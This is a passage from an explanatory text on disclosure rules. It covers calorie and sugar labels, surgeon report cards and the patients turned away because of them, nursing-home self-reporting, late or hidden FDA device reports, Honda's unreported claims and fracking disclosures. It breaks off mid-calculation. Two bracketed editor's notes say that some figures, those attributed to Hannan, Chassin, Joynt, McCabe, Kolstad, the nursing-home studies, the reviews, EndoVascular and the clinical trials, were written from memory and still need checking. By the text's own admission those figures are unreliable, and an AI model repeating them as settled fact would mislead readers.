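Changes to the menu could matter more, because they also reach customers who ignore the label. Anna Grummon and colleagues (2021) followed the menus of 59 large American chains from 2012 to 2019. Items introduced after labeling had about 113 fewer calories than items introduced before it, a drop of roughly a quarter. Calories in items that stayed on the menu did not change significantly.

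That difference matters because only a change to an existing item is reformulation. Suppose a menu has ten items averaging 600 calories and the chain adds two salads of 450. The average falls to

(10 × 600 + 2 × 450) ÷ 12 = 575 calories,

but someone who orders the usual burger eats exactly as much as before. The salads help only if people choose them over something heavier.

### When companies change the recipe

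Chile's warning labels gave companies a clearer reason to reformulate. Since 2016, packaged foods above set limits for sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories have had to carry a black "high in" octagon. The first sugar limit for solid foods was 22.5 grams per 100 grams, and the government later lowered it in steps to 10. Under the first limit, a company could remove the sugar label from a cereal with 24 grams by cutting the sugar slightly, but a cereal cut from 40 grams to 30 would still carry it.

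Nano Barahona and colleagues (2023) found that companies reformulated many breakfast cereals to fall just below the limits. This resembles the spike at 90 in Los Angeles, except that a laboratory can check the sugar in a cereal. Companies also had reasons beyond the label itself to reformulate, because Chile banned schools from selling foods with an octagon and restricted advertising of those foods to children.

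American trans-fat labels worked without a warning symbol. From January 2006, food companies had to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, on the nutrition panel. They could print zero if a serving contained less than half a gram, a threshold much like Chile's. Many companies changed their oils before or soon after the deadline. Hubert Vesper and colleagues (2012) found that trans-fat levels in the blood of a sample of white American adults fell by 58 percent between 2000 and 2009. The fall was real, since blood tests do not depend on what companies report. But lawsuits, bad publicity and New York City's restaurant ban also pressed companies to cut trans fat, so the fall can't all be attributed to the label.

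A company may change a product even if few customers read the label, because it usually sells everyone the same recipe. Suppose a cereal has a million buyers, each worth $2 a year in profit, and a sugar warning would drive away 3 percent of them, for a loss of $60,000 a year. If a new recipe that avoids the warning costs $40,000 a year, the company will adopt it, and the 970,000 people who would have ignored the warning will get less sugar too.

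If the new recipe tastes worse and 2 percent of all buyers leave, the company loses another $40,000 and does better to keep the old recipe and accept the warning. People who never read labels can therefore prevent a change as well as benefit from one. Most people could not taste the difference when a company replaced trans fat, but they would notice a smaller burger. A restaurant also has little to gain from cutting that burger from 750 calories to 700, because the cut removes no warning and earns no better grade.

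## Do public report cards improve hospital care?

Unlike a restaurant's hygiene grade, a surgeon's death rate depends partly on how sick the patients were. Health departments that publish death rates try to adjust for this, but the adjustment is never complete. A surgeon can therefore improve the published rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die, and surgeons seem to have done both in the early years of American report cards.

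### Correcting for sicker patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons that November. New Jersey followed in 1997, and its Department of Health counts it among five states that have issued such reports. New York still publishes its figures, and West Side Spirit's *Lenox Hill’s Cardiac Program Ranked among New York State’s Best* (2023) suggests that hospitals still care about them.

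To correct for differences between patients, statisticians use records from the whole state to estimate how age, diabetes, earlier heart damage and so on affect the chance of dying. Adding up these estimated risks for one surgeon's patients gives the number of deaths to expect from an average surgeon. The published score is then

adjusted rate = actual deaths ÷ expected deaths × statewide death rate.

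Suppose the statewide rate is 3 percent. An average surgeon has 90 patients with a 3 percent risk each, and 10 with a real risk of 20 percent because their arteries are badly scarred. The formula ignores scarring and credits those ten with a risk of 5 percent. On average 2.7 + 2 = 4.7 patients will die, but the formula expects only 2.7 + 0.5 = 3.2 deaths, so the surgeon's score is

4.7 ÷ 3.2 × 3 ≈ 4.4 percent.

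If the surgeon declines the ten patients, the score falls to 3 percent. If three of them would die without surgery and only two with it, the surgeon's score improves but one more patient dies. If the formula had fully accounted for their 20 percent risk of dying in surgery, declining them would not have improved the score.

Even with a fair formula, a surgeon's published death rate can be high by chance. An average surgeon who expects three deaths in 100 operations has about a one in twelve chance of six or more, which would at least double the published rate. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that a surgeon who fears such a result more than he values an equally lucky one will avoid patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. Less skilled surgeons also have another reason to prefer healthy patients, because their results with those patients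 are almost as good as those of skilled surgeons.

### Fewer deaths among patients who had surgery

[Note: the figures from Hannan, Chassin, Joynt, McCabe and Kolstad, and those for nursing homes and the systematic reviews, come from memory and need checking at the source.]

Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate had fallen 41 percent, from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. The unadjusted rate fell only 21 percent, from 3.52 to 2.78 percent. The rest of the improvement came from the adjustment formula, which rated the later patients as much sicker. They may have been sicker, or hospitals may have started recording more of their illnesses because each one raised the number of expected deaths. More thorough recording would lower the adjusted rate even if care had not improved.

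Some of the improvement was clearly real. Mark Chassin and colleagues described a hospital in Albany that investigated its poor score and traced the problem to emergency patients, 11 of whom had died in 1992 out of 42. Its doctors began stabilizing these patients before operating, and the next year none of the 54 died. Eric Peterson and colleagues compared New York with the rest of the country. According to Dranove and colleagues, the resulting estimate was a 0.7 percentage point reduction in the rate of death within 30 days of surgery.

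All these studies counted only patients who had the operation, so any improvement they found could have come from better surgery or from surgeons refusing to operate on the sickest. In one survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

### Counting the patients who were turned away

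Dranove and colleagues instead followed everyone who might have needed the operation. They used records from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, to study about 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons' preferences have little effect on which patients reach the hospital. By 1994, 16 percent of these patients had bypass surgery within a year.

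They compared New York and Pennsylvania with all other states, and then with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. As a measure of how sick patients already were, they used hospital spending on each patient in the year before. Between 1990 and 1994 its average changed as follows:

| | New York and Pennsylvania | Three neighboring states | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
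| Bypass patients | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

Heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but surgeons in the two report-card states shifted toward healthier bypass patients.

Healthier heart attack patients, meaning those with no hospital stay in the previous year, had more bypass operations but gained little from them. Their rate of readmission for heart failure fell by 0.2 percentage points, and their hospital bills rose.

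Bypass surgery did not increase among sicker patients, and they had less angioplasty, a procedure that opens the artery with a small balloon. The share who had angioplasty within a year fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, from about 9 percent, and treatment often came later. Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 points and repeat heart attacks by 0.4 points. The effect on deaths is less clear because the estimate depends on when the report cards began affecting care. If they did so in both states in 1993, deaths among sicker patients rose by 0.8 points. If New York's did so from 1991, the rise is smaller and could be due to chance.

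The cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals in the two states took on more of the severely ill, which helps those patients if teaching hospitals are better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the cards left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

The researchers then repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier studies had done. The share who died within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point, so whether the report cards seemed to help or harm depended on which patients in the Medicare records were analyzed.

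### How large was the harm?

Prior hospital spending is a crude measure of illness, since about 70 percent of the heart attack patients had none. It also conflicts with New York's clinical records, which show bypass patients getting sicker. The Medicare bills are probably a better guide to whether those patients were getting sicker, because hospitals had no reason to alter the previous year's bills to improve a surgeon's score.

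The harm to sicker patients also looks too large to be explained by the change in their treatment. In the national comparison, the combined rate of bypass surgery and angioplasty fell by less than 2 percentage points, but readmissions for heart failure rose by slightly more than 2. Even if every patient who missed a procedure had later been readmitted, that would not explain the whole rise. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and general caution about invasive treatment also harmed patients. The comparison with neighboring states is easier to believe, because in it the two procedures fell by about 3 points in total and readmissions rose by 1.5.

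Only two states had report cards, so something else that happened to heart patients there could have affected the results. The main findings held when the researchers allowed the two states to have their own long-run trend, but that adjustment wouldn't account for a sudden change. The data also end four years after New York's first report, too soon for bad surgeons to have retired or for hospitals to have trained better ones.

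Later studies of angioplasty provide stronger evidence that public reporting leads doctors to avoid risky patients than that it harms patients overall. Karen Joynt and colleagues (2012) found that heart attack patients in three states with public reports were less likely to get angioplasty (38 percent, compared with 43 percent elsewhere) but no more likely to die. Perhaps some of the procedures they didn't get would not have helped. James McCabe and colleagues (2016) studied what happened after New York's reports stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. Doctors began treating more of these patients, and their death rate fell by more than in comparison states, so the exclusion seems to have helped this group at least.

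### Public reports, private reports and none

A Wisconsin study tested whether publishing hospitals' results does more than giving hospitals those results privately. In 2001 an employers' cooperative rated 24 hospitals around Madison on deaths and complications, published the ratings in the local newspaper and sent them to employees' homes. No law required this, but the hospitals had no say in it. Researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to get a private report on their own performance or no report.

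Nine months later, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve. Many blamed their poor maternity scores on heavy bleeding after birth. Among hospitals with poor scores, 88 percent of those in the public report were working to reduce it, compared with 27 percent of those with a private report and 9 percent of those with none. The Madison hospitals also complained most about the quality of the data, especially those that had scored badly.

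According to The Hospitalist, nearly a dozen studies have examined whether public reports prompt hospitals to do improvement work, and they fairly consistently find that the reports do. That work need not lead to better care. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, checked the results after two years. Of the eight hospitals in the public report that started with worse-than-expected maternity scores, only one still scored that badly. In the private-report group, two-thirds of the poor scorers were still poor, as were almost as large a share in the no-report group. Regression to the mean should have helped all three groups alike, so it can't easily explain the difference.

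But eight hospitals is a small sample, and the Madison hospitals were not chosen at random. In a second analysis that gave more weight to large hospitals, public and private reports worked equally well, and both worked better than none. Public reports did better than private ones in this analysis only when the researchers dropped one large hospital whose score had worsened, and it is risky to drop a case after seeing the results. The study gives decent evidence that feedback helps and weaker evidence that making it public helps more.

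Hibbard and colleagues found no shift of patients toward better-rated hospitals in 2,234 hospital stays. At first, only 4 percent of people who had come across the report used it to choose or recommend a hospital. Most doctors in the area worked with a single hospital, so changing hospitals usually meant changing doctors. But people remembered the ratings, and almost half of those who knew of the report had discussed it with someone within two years. Hospital managers had told the researchers they expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share.

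### Pride or patients?

Jonathan Kolstad (2013) tried to measure how much surgeons' response to Pennsylvania's report cards depended on patient demand. He used patients' choices to estimate how much business each surgeon stood to gain by improving, and he also estimated how much surgeons learned from the cards about their own performance. Their response to what they learned was about four times as large as their response to patient demand. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Kolstad thinks that people who use quality reports to change consumers' behavior may be targeting the wrong audience.

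The effect could be small even with a ratio of four to one. If demand lowers a surgeon's death rate by 0.05 percentage points, an effect four times as large lowers it by only 0.2 points. Kolstad also measured improvement by risk-adjusted deaths, so some of the improvement might come from surgeons choosing patients whose risk the formula overstates.

Still, both studies suggest that report cards work mainly by affecting the people being rated, with patients playing a small part. It is less clear whether the scores have to be public. If surgeons simply want to do well, a confidential letter showing how they rank should work almost as well as publishing the rankings in a newspaper. The stronger response to public reports in Wisconsin seems to count against this, but the private reports there also contained less information about how other hospitals had done. The Madison hospitals may have worked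 harder because everyone could see their scores, or because they could compare themselves with other hospitals. Plant managers seem to have responded to greenhouse gas disclosures for the second reason. Both explanations could apply to the surgeons in Kolstad's study, who could see their colleagues' scores and knew that their colleagues could see theirs.

### Nursing homes that supplied their own scores

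Since 2008, the federal agency that runs Medicare has rated American nursing homes from one to five stars. The rating combines government inspection results, staffing levels and measures of residents' health. For years, the homes themselves reported the data on staffing and health.

Families responded more to these stars than patients in Wisconsin did to hospital ratings. Rachel Werner and colleagues (2016) estimated that one-star homes typically lost 8 percent of their market share and five-star homes gained about 6 percent. That gave homes a reason to improve care, but also to report better numbers.

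In 2018 the agency began taking staffing figures from payroll records, which are harder to inflate. Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten homes then had lower staffing than they had previously reported, and the average difference across all homes was 12 percent lower. The health measures still relied on the homes' own assessments. Prachi Sanghavi and colleagues (2020) used hospital bills to identify residents who had been seriously injured in falls, and found that the homes had reported only 57.5 percent of those falls. Some omissions were surely careless, but an unreported fall improves a home's score whether or not the omission was deliberate.

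### When selection outweighs improvement

In a systematic review, Paolo Campanella and colleagues (2016) pooled ten studies and found 15 percent lower mortality with public reporting. In a Cochrane review with stricter inclusion criteria, David Metcalfe and colleagues (2018) found twelve usable studies. They concluded, with low confidence, that publishing results may slightly improve some patient outcomes and may make little or no difference to which providers people use. The stricter review is the better guide, since many studies of report cards lack a good comparison group. Pooling also can't reveal harm to patients whom doctors turned away if the studies count only treated patients.

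The number turned away needn't be large to cancel the benefit. Suppose report cards really do cut deaths among bypass patients by 0.7 percentage points, Peterson's figure, and that a patient whom surgeons refuse is 10 points more likely to die without the operation. If surgeons refuse a share *s* of candidates, the two effects balance when

0.7 × (1 − *s*) = 10 × *s*, so *s* = 0.7 ÷ 10.7 ≈ 6.5 percent.

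Refusing more than about one candidate in fifteen would then cause more deaths than the better surgery prevents. If refused patients are only 2 points worse off, surgeons could refuse about a quarter of candidates before the harm outweighed the benefit.

Selection is therefore most dangerous when doctors can see risks that the formula misses and can easily turn patients away, and when those patients badly need treatment. Bypass surgery in the early 1990s met all three conditions. Maternity wards have much less freedom to refuse a woman in labor, which may be one reason the Wisconsin results look better. Dranove and colleagues suggest rating hospitals on everyone who arrives with a given illness, whether or not they have surgery. A hospital would then gain nothing by refusing to operate on a heart attack patient who would die without surgery, because the death would count against it anyway.

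## How complete are the safety reports that manufacturers must file?

Medicare had records of every heart attack whose treatment it paid for, so Dranove and colleagues could count the heart patients whom surgeons had turned away. Nobody keeps a similar record of every pacemaker that fails or surgical stapler that jams. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, learns of most of these failures from the manufacturers, because the law requires them to report what they know. Many reports arrive late, and some describe a death as something else. For about twenty years, the FDA also let companies keep millions of incidents out of its public database.

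### What a device maker has to report

According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must file a report when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. It has 30 days to report after learning of the event, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but don't have to report malfunctions.

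According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives more than two million reports a year and has published them since 1999 in a database called MAUDE, which it planned to merge into a larger system in 2026. More than 95 percent of the reports come from manufacturers.

The company decides which complaints it has to report. In 2018 a patient died who had been using a Medtronic insulin pump that was hard to program. According to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*, Medtronic said it did not report the death to MAUDE because the patient had died of a stroke and pneumonia and the alleged malfunction had not contributed. Medtronic may well be right, but a manufacturer that reports a death risks lawsuits and perhaps a recall, so it has an incentive to conclude that its device was not involved. A chemical plant has a similar conflict of interest when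 it estimates its own emissions.

### Late reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date each company said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. It covered 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. According to the journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71 percent of reports arrived within 30 days, another 4.5 percent within six months, and 9.1 percent later. The other 15.5 percent had missing or impossible dates.

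About 600,000 reports were definitely late, which is 16 percent of those with valid dates. The share was higher for high-risk devices (22.4 percent) than for low-risk ones (6.9 percent). The press release's figure of more than 1.2 million late reports includes the reports without usable dates.

Three companies filed more than half of the late reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). Becton Dickinson filed 25.2 percent, Medtronic 19.5 percent and Dentsply 10.1 percent. Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for roughly 42,000 of them, or 7 percent, and its manufacturer filed them all in the month it recalled the device.

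Everhart and colleagues could study only the reports that companies eventually filed, so a company that never files some reports can have a lower late rate than one that files them late. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 events to report. One files 900 on time and 100 late, and the other files 600 on time and never files the rest. The first has a late rate of 10 percent and the second a late rate of zero. Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of two million old service records, which it carried out after an inspection in March 2020. If so, many of its late reports corrected an earlier failure to report, and the company would have had a lower late rate if it had never reviewed those records.

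Drug makers have a similar duty to report, within 15 days, side effects that are serious and not listed on the label. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, examined more than 1.6 million reports and found that just under 10 percent were late. Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA by* (2015) puts the number of late reports at 160,383, of which 40,464 involved a death. Reports of deaths were more likely to be late, perhaps because companies spent longer checking them, although the rule allows no extra time for this.

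The device reports show no such pattern. Manufacturers filed about 7 percent of death reports late, compared with 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. They may take more care over deaths, but they may also file some deaths in other categories.

### Deaths under another heading

If the cause of a patient's death is unknown, the FDA requires the company to report the event as a death. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) used software to find reports whose text indicated that a patient had died, and researchers read a random sample of 1,000. For 23 percent of these, companies and other reporters had chosen injury, malfunction or another category, or left the category blank.

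The FDA manually reviews every report marked as a death but doesn't have enough staff to review most of the others, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). A report filed in the wrong category may therefore be public and complete without anyone at the agency reading it.

### Reports that only the FDA could see

In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, surgeon Douglas Kwazneski describes a stapler locking up while he helped remove an appendix. He searched the public database for similar failures and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either had a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

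The FDA had let some manufacturers file reports that did not appear in its public database. Under its alternative summary program, which began in 1997, a company could ask to report well-known problems in a periodic spreadsheet instead of one by one. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the FDA received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the program. Robert Califf, who ran the agency for part of 2016, said he had never heard of the program.

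Before the FDA began the program, about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Shuren defended the program in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* as a way to free reviewers to look for new dangers. It may have been a sensible way to run a regulator, but it left surgeons choosing a stapler with a public record that missed more than 99 percent of the reported problems.

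The FDA ended the program in June 2019, three months after the KFF Health News investigation, and published its files, which covered 5.7 million incidents by KFF Health News' count. ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* estimated that the release roughly doubled the number of reports the public could see. The agency also reviewed the safety of staplers and put them under stricter oversight in 2021. It had been receiving the stapler reports for years, so publicity probably did more than the reports alone to prompt these steps.

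Companies can still summarize malfunctions, though not deaths or serious injuries, under a replacement program. Its reports are public, but some undercount events. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues of 6,308 summary reports filed since July 2019. In 423 of them, the manufacturer entered "1" as the number of events when there were more, which left 11,902 events out of the count.

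### Why nobody knows how much is missing

The FDA may not learn of a device problem because a doctor doesn't tell the manufacturer or because the manufacturer doesn't tell the FDA. In the surveys pooled by *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45 percent of health professionals had come across a problem caused by a device, but only about 17 percent had ever reported one. If manufacturers learned of 20 percent of malfunctions and reported 90 percent of those, the FDA would learn of 18 percent. If they reported every malfunction they knew of, that would rise only to 20 percent.

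One widely repeated Australian estimate is that companies and hospitals officially report about 0.5 percent of adverse device events. Applying that figure to deaths is risky, as *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* shows. Germany recorded about 17 device-related deaths a year, so a 0.5 percent reporting rate would put the true number at 17 ÷ 0.005 = 3,400. According to the article, this is too high because people report deaths more often than minor faults.

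A second, independent list gives a better estimate. Suppose a medical society's registry lists 200 failures of an implant, and the FDA has 150 reports of failures, 60 of which also appear in the registry. The FDA has heard about 60 of the registry's 200 cases, or 30 percent. If it has heard about the same share of all failures, the total is

150 ÷ 0.30 = 500.

The two lists together contain 150 + 200 − 60 = 290 different failures, so 210 of the estimated 500 appear on neither. The true total is probably higher, because a serious failure is more likely than a minor one to reach both lists. Matching records between the lists is also difficult. The FDA removes personal details from public reports, and Abbott, which makes a clip for leaking heart valves, said its registry data came without patient identifiers.

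Lawsuits can also reveal missing reports. After researchers at Johns Hopkins pointed out how few injuries the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot had reported, the company sent the FDA a summary of about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some dating back to 2004. Such allegations may be unproven, and few people sue over a malfunction that didn't harm them. Hospital and insurance records cover more patients, and hospital bills have already revealed falls that nursing homes left out of their own reports. But those records would have to show which device each patient received, so Everhart and colleagues want them to include the identifying code now printed on device labels.

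### When a rising count is good news

The FDA's files contain about 304,000 device records for 2010 and 2.9 million for 2025. The number grew because more people use devices, the FDA switched manufacturers to electronic reporting in 2015, and the agency closed a program that had kept reports out of its public database, MAUDE, not because devices became nine times as dangerous. Medtronic reported 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its reporting exemption had ended.

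A rise in reported malfunctions could reflect either more harm or better reporting. If reported malfunctions double while reported deaths stay level, better reporting is the likelier explanation, since companies probably overlook deaths less often than malfunctions. A registry or hospital data would be a better check, because a change in how manufacturers report would not affect them.

This ambiguity makes disclosure less effective at changing how companies behave. A former manager in the industry told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports and use them to persuade a doctor to switch products. If doctors compare raw counts, the manufacturer that reports most thoroughly may lose sales to one that reports less.

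### How outsiders caught Honda

[Note: the figures for EndoVascular Technologies and for clinical trials come from memory and need checking at the source.]

The law that created the rollover ratings in 2000 also required car makers to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quarterly reports of claims that their vehicles had killed or injured someone. The reports were meant to alert the agency early to defects like those in Firestone's tires. From July 2003 to June 2014, Honda left out 1,729 such claims, about 61 percent of the total. It reported only 1,114, according to Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*. Eight of the missing claims involved ruptured Takata air bags, which led to one of the largest recalls in history, according to Nawaguna (2015) in *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths*.

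In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of December 2014, Honda attributed its reporting failure mostly to clerical errors. Staff had not entered the dates when some claims arrived, and a coding fault dropped other cases. Honda had also read the word "notice" too narrowly, which excluded some third-party documents. According to Young, writing for Investing.com, Honda had known about the failure since 2011 but did not comply until late 2014.

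NHTSA could not have found the missing claims by reading Honda's reports. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, found evidence of the problem and asked for an investigation, and questions also came up during the Takata inquiry. An audit of Honda's files then found that 1,729 death and injury claims were missing. Honda paid two $35 million penalties, one for these claims, or about $20,000 per claim, and one for unreported warranty claims and similar records. It also had to file the missing reports and pay for two outside audits, with the findings made public.

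In the best-known device case, EndoVascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, failed to report more than 2,600 malfunctions of its graft for repairing weakened arteries. Some occurred in operations after which patients died. Employees wrote anonymously to warn the FDA, and in 2003 the company pleaded guilty to ten felonies and agreed to pay $92.4 million.

### Clinical trials that never reported

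Missing clinical trial results are much easier to find than missing accident reports, because researchers must register a trial around the time it begins. A 2007 law requires sponsors of most trials of drugs and devices sold in the United States to post results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing. Anyone can list the trials that ended more than a year ago and see which have no results. Accidents involving implants or AI systems can't be registered in advance, so there is no similar list to check reports against.

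The readers are also experts, mainly doctors and researchers who combine the results of many trials to judge whether a treatment works. Visibility and expert readers have not been enough to make all sponsors comply. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that only 41 percent had reported on time and 64 percent had reported at all. Companies did better than universities, so the cause was probably often neglect rather than a wish to hide bad results.

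The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had never done so when the study came out. The editor of the journal that published Ma and colleagues' study complained in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* that the agency had taken no disciplinary action over late drug reports either.

### Audits, penalties and a second source

A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of reporting with the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose full reporting would cost it $5 million in recalls and lost sales. If it has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed

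$5 million ÷ 0.10 = $50 million

before honesty is cheaper. With clinical trials, the chance of detection was close to 100 percent but the penalty was zero, so the threat was worth nothing. With Honda, the eventual penalty was large, but the company went eleven years without paying it.

Random audits can raise the chance of detection cheaply. If a company has failed to report 5 percent of the complaints it should have reported, an auditor who checks 60 of them at random will find no omissions with a probability of only

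0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6 percent.

The auditor needs access to the company's complaint files, though, and can find only what the company kept. A lower penalty for companies that promptly correct their own omissions would also help. If Becton Dickinson had faced the same fine for unfiled reports it found itself as for those an inspector found, it would have had less reason to look. But the lower penalty should not cover a company that waits three years to report a failure it knows about.

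Everhart and colleagues suggest warning letters, follow-up enforcement and a public list of the manufacturers with the most late reports. These measures require staff, but according to AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), the government laid off about 180 people at the FDA's device center in February 2025, though it later reinstated some. Everhart expected the cuts to mainly affect monitoring of devices already in use.

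Independent data, such as hospital records, are probably more useful than either audits or fines because they can also reveal failures that doctors never report to the manufacturer. Manufacturers also have much less to gain from omitting a failure that hospital records will reveal anyway. But independent data sources take longer to build, and the FDA still needs the manufacturer to explain why a device failed.

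## Who turns disclosed data into pressure on companies?

The FDA tightened its oversight of surgical staplers only after reporters found the hidden reports, added them up and explained them to people who used staplers.

Few people do this work themselves, even for decisions that matter a lot to them. In Wisconsin, few people who had seen the hospital ratings used them to choose a hospital. In a consultancy's survey of American college applicants, at least three-quarters paid little attention to any single ranking (Art & Science Group, *‘U.S. News’ Rankings Not the ‘Behemoth’ Perceived*). Raw disclosures are much harder to use than these simple ratings and lists.

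American oil and gas companies file forms listing the chemicals they pump into each well. A resident who looks up a well finds chemical names and percentages. For this data to put pressure on a company, someone has to pick out the wells that matter, such as those upstream of a reservoir, and compare or rank their operators. Someone also has to explain whether 0.01 percent of a biocide is dangerous, and tell people who would object. Those people then need a way to hurt the company if it ignores them, such as opposing its next permit.

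### From pounds to risk

The Toxics Release Inventory offers a test of how much it matters whether someone explains the data. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2009) compared American states that only passed on the inventory's data with states that processed it into more refined reports. In states that only passed on the data, plants released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the risk to health hardly changed. The risk fell significantly in states that processed the data. Bae and colleagues concluded that passing on the data without processing it was ineffective and sometimes counterproductive.

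This can happen because the raw data count pounds, and as Canada's figures showed, pounds can fall while the danger rises. Suppose a plant releases 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent and 100 pounds of a chemical that is 1,000 times as toxic per pound. Halving the solvent cuts the plant's total by almost 50 percent but its toxicity-weighted total by only

5,000 ÷ (10,000 + 100 × 1,000) ≈ 4.5 percent.

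Halving the toxic chemical cuts the weighted total by about 45 percent, but the total in pounds by only 0.5 percent. A neighbor who sees only pounds will therefore praise a plant that cuts more pounds, even if its weighted total falls less.

States chose how much processing to do, and a state that pays analysts to study toxic releases may also press plants in other ways. Tougher officials could therefore explain some of the fall in risk. But they would probably have reduced the pounds released as well as the risk, so the contrast between the two measures is some evidence that plants respond to whichever figure people see.

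### The same facts in a different order

Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, studied the college guide in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. When the magazine ranked colleges, moving up one place brought a college about 1 percent more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically with the same data alongside, Luca and Smith found that the rank implied by the data had no effect on applications. Readers apparently didn't work out the order themselves, although they had the data to do so.

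This could be true even if most applicants ignore the rankings. If only a quarter of applicants pay attention, their applications need to rise by 4 percent per place to produce a 1 percent rise overall. A fairly small group of attentive readers can therefore change application numbers enough for a college to notice.

Ranking also exaggerates small differences. Two colleges that score 71.2 and 71.1 are practically the same, but applicants respond to one being ranked higher. The study measures only what applicants did, not how colleges responded. A college that wants more applications can improve its teaching or just try to raise its rank.

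### Fracking and the local newspaper

The most detailed evidence on intermediaries comes from hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals into deep rock to release oil and gas. Much of the water comes back up, mixed with salty water from the rock, and spills can pollute streams. Starting around 2010, many American states required operators to publish their names and the location and chemicals of each newly fractured well. These disclosures don't include pollution figures, and when salt turns up in a stream that drains an area with many wells, it is hard to tell which operator spilled it.

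*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) used 325,351 readings of stream and river water from 2006 to 2019. The readings don't rely on companies' reports and began before the disclosure rules, so the study avoids the two worst problems with the toxic-release evidence. States also adopted their rules at different times. In areas with fracking, levels of four salts typical of fracking wastewater fell by 9 to 14 percent relative to nearby areas without it, though the fall for one salt was generally not statistically significant. The first draft (2023) gave a range from 4.4 percent for strontium to 17.8 percent for chloride, so the size of the fall depends on the method.

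Salt levels did not fall significantly where companies drilled only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover. Levels normally jump three to six months after drilling begins on a fracked well, when large amounts of wastewater reach the surface. After the rules, that jump was 22 percent smaller. Spills also became less common in the four states with usable records. Bonetti and colleagues roughly estimate that more than 90 percent of the improvement came from cleaner operation and the rest from drilling fewer wells.

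After the rules took effect, local newspapers ran more articles about fracking's environmental effects, campaign groups reported more volunteers, and protests became more frequent. Salt levels fell further where a local newspaper or environmental group already existed, and where listed companies owned more of the wells. They also fell further as FracFocus, the website that holds the forms, became easier to use. In 2015 the site began offering the chemical data as a single machine-readable database, after years of complaints from SkyTruth, an environmental group.

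Places with newspapers and campaign groups may also have residents who sue or know whom to call at the state agency, so some of the extra improvement may have nothing to do with the press. The website changes are more persuasive evidence because they changed how easily people could use the forms without changing who lived near the wells.

The fall in salt levels is odd, because the forms covered chemicals and the salts come mostly from the rock. Operators reported using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals, but salt levels fell about as much where the mixes had changed little as where they had changed a lot. The most likely explanation is that publicity made any accident more damaging to companies, so they took more care with wastewater. Companies copying each other's recipes explains the result less well, though managers' comparisons with competitors seem to have mattered for greenhouse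 gases.

The threat of a cost also helps explain why the improvement was modest. Bonetti and colleagues cite an estimate that handling and treating wastewater properly adds about $1.6 million to the cost of a well. Suppose an operator plans 100 wells, expects to make $5 million on each, and fears that protesters will win a local ban. Paying the full $1.6 million per well makes sense only if it lowers the chance of a ban by roughly

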